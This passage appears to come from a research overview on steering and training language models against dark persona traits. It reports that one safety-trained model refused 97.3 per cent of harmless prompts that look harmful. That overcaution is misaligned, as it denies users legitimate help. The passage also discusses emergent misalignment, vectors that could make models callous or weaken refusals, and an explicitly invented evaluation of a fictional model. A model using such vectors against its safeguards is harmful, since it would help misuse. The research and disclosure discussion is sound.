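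Preventive steering can reduce a trait that a model already has, so it is relevant to a model that has tested positive. After further training on evil data, a model that was already very evil scored 61 points lower with preventive steering than without it.

Seemingly similar operations during training had quite different effects. The last two rows of the table come from Drake and Eberstadt.

| Operation during fine-tuning | Training data | Comparison run | With the operation |
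|---|---|---|---|
| Add the "evil" vector | Openly evil answers | Score of 91.7 | Score of 33.3 |
| Subtract the misalignment direction | Bad medical advice | 24% misaligned | 50% misaligned |
| Delete the misalignment direction | Insecure code | 5.1% misaligned | 2.0% misaligned |

The comparison run in the last row deleted a random direction, and its rates cover only coherent prose. The training data differ, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. A recommendation to "remove the evil direction" could mean either of the last two operations, which had opposite effects.

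Capability tests may miss steering's side effects. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, applied the method to hallucination and sycophancy in three models. Coherence remained stable, and MMLU scores moved by no more than 2.1 points in any series of doses. Yet steering against hallucination cut Qwen2.5-7B's harmful compliance on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 72.3 to 4.4 per cent. Training on the hallucination data had probably weakened the model's refusals, so the steering may mostly have prevented that damage.

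The safety benchmarks gave conflicting results for sycophancy. In Qwen2.5-14B, the HarmBench rate stayed at 48 per cent, the StrongREJECT score fell from 67 to 61 per cent, and compliance with unsafe requests in XSTest rose from 42 to 59 per cent. An evaluator using only one benchmark could have reported no change, an improvement or a decline in safety, depending on the benchmark. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the differences may be noise.

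### Training on personality instead of harm

Developers can also train a model's character without using harmful requests. In *Latent Personality Alignment* (May 2026), Le, Williams-King and colleagues trained models on 66 short statements about personality. The models learned to agree with statements about being careful and cooperative, and to disagree with ones about malice, sycophancy and making things up.

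They used latent adversarial training. For each statement, an algorithm looks for the small change to the activations, *δ*, that does most to produce the wrong answer. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right answer anyway:

minimise over the weights: max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of loss(activations + *δ*)

Here *ε* limits the size of the change. The procedure is a little like steering a model toward bad character and training it to resist.

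On Llama-3-8B, compliance with plain harmful requests fell from 17 to 5 per cent, and the success rate of one automated attack fell from 27 per cent to zero. The average failure rate on other harm benchmarks fell from 6.9 to 2.6 per cent. But the trained model refused 97.3 per cent of a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, so much of its apparent safety may be a general tendency to refuse anything that looks suspicious.

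In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026, revised in July), Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues trained models only to reject undesirable statements, which in their method preserved general ability better than including desirable ones. Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests fell to nearly zero, but its refusals of the harmless prompts rose from 53 to 66 per cent. Mistral-7B's compliance with plain harmful requests fell from 79 to 33 per cent.

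It is less clear that good character caused the improvement. When Le and colleagues reversed the answers, one attack's success rate rose from 26 to 38 per cent, above the rate for the untrained model. This suggests that the traits matter. But Merzouk and colleagues also reduced compliance with plain harmful requests to 5 per cent or less using reversed answers, shuffled answers or statements about irrelevant traits, though those versions lost much more general ability. The choice of statements may therefore do more to preserve ability than to produce refusals.

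Both teams worked with models of seven or eight billion parameters and measured refusal and general ability, not callousness or manipulation. After such training, an evaluator would have to repeat the dark-trait test with a new steering vector and examine the model's choices as well as its questionnaire answers.

### What to publish

A detailed account of how to make a model callous could help somebody who wants such a model, but keeping the questionnaires secret would protect little because they are already public, as are Grant and colleagues' code and data. Lulla and colleagues needed only 36 statements to build a Machiavellian variant, and anyone can write down the darkest answer to each. A person who wants manipulative text can also just write a prompt, and prompting changed Llama's answers more than steering did. Secrecy would prevent other researchers from checking a vector's overlap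 with refusal or running controls that the original team left out.

Ready-made weights and vectors are easier to misuse than a questionnaire. Someone who starts from a questionnaire still has to prepare the data, choose the settings and discard broken versions, while someone who downloads a finished vector with its layer and dose only has to run it. How the data is prepared can determine whether an attack works. Vetter and colleagues found that training on human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, whereas training on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. If vectors transfer between fine-tuned copies of a model, as Aneja and colleagues report, one published vector could work on many models.

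Nghiem and colleagues released their code but not their harmful fine-tuned models. For dark traits, it seems similarly reasonable to publish the statements, prompts, code and all results, including failed controls, but to share weights and vectors only with researchers who ask for them. The case for withholding a vector is strongest when the vector also weakens refusal, since that would help with many kinds of misuse. The case is weak when the vector only raises questionnaire scores.

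### A worked report

The following report concerns Alder-30B, an invented model with public weights, and all its numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim to test | The model has a latent tendency to exploit colleagues |
| Version | Alder-30B 2.1, with its default system prompt |
| Method | Vector from exploitative minus fair answers, added at one middle layer |
| Behavioural measure | 40 workplace tasks, five runs each, in which the model chooses between actions with stated payoffs |
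| Rule for choosing the dose | Highest dose that keeps 95% of answers coherent on 20 separate tasks |
| Independent models | One |

The doses in the next table are fractions of an average activation's length. The rule selected 0.04.

| Dose | Coherent answers, of 200 | Exploitative answers | Share of coherent answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 8 | 4% | 4% |
| 0.02 | 198 | 18 | 9% | 9% |
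| 0.04 | 194 | 35 | 18% | 17.5% |
| 0.06 | 172 | 57 | 33% | 28.5% |
| 0.08 | 110 | 58 | 53% | 29% |

Only coherent answers can count as exploitative here. Between the two highest doses, the exploitative share of coherent answers rises by 20 points, but the model gives only one more exploitative answer. Real studies have the same problem. In one of Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, the misalignment rate was 3.55 per cent of all answers but 4.92 per cent of coherent ones. The Alder report bases its main result, a rise of 13.5 points at the chosen dose, on all answers. If the change has a standard deviation of 30 points across the 40 tasks, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 4 to 23 points.

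| Control at dose 0.04 | Exploitative answers |
|---|---|
| 20 random vectors | 4.5% on average, 8% at most |
| Exploitation vector reversed | 1% |
| Agreeableness vector | 6% |
| Exploitation vector without its refusal overlap | 16% |
| Prompt to play an exploitative character | 88% |
| Exploitation vector, with the order of the two actions reversed | 17% |

The evaluator built two more vectors from separately written prompts, and these produced exploitative answers 15 and 20 per cent of the time. Repeating the whole procedure is more informative than resampling the same answers. Resampling made Drake and Eberstadt's directions look almost exact, with a reliability of about 0.98, but directions from separately trained copies had cosine similarities of only 0.75 to 0.84.

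Other measures at the chosen dose changed little. Accuracy on a test of written reasoning fell from 81 to 79 per cent. Harmful compliance rose from 3 to 5 per cent on one benchmark and fell from 6 to 5 per cent on another. The SD3 score, which the report lists separately as a self-report measure, rose from 2.6 to 3.1.

Because the claim is about a latent tendency, the evaluator also steered the model toward two harmless traits that were equally rare before steering. Gloomy answers rose from 4 to 19 per cent and superstitious ones from 4 to 16 per cent. Exploitative answers reached 17.5 per cent, which is between the two.

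The results therefore support the conclusion that a small push toward exploitation made this version choose exploitative actions about four times as often on these tasks. Neither the random vectors nor the agreeableness vector had a comparable effect. The results don't establish that the model has a latent tendency to exploit people, because harmless traits responded just as readily. They also don't show whether Alder is worse than its competitors, because only one model was tested.

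Eight answers were exploitative even without steering, so they may deserve attention first. The evaluator could read them, write more tasks like the ones that produced them, and use the larger set of tasks to compare version 2.1 with the next release.
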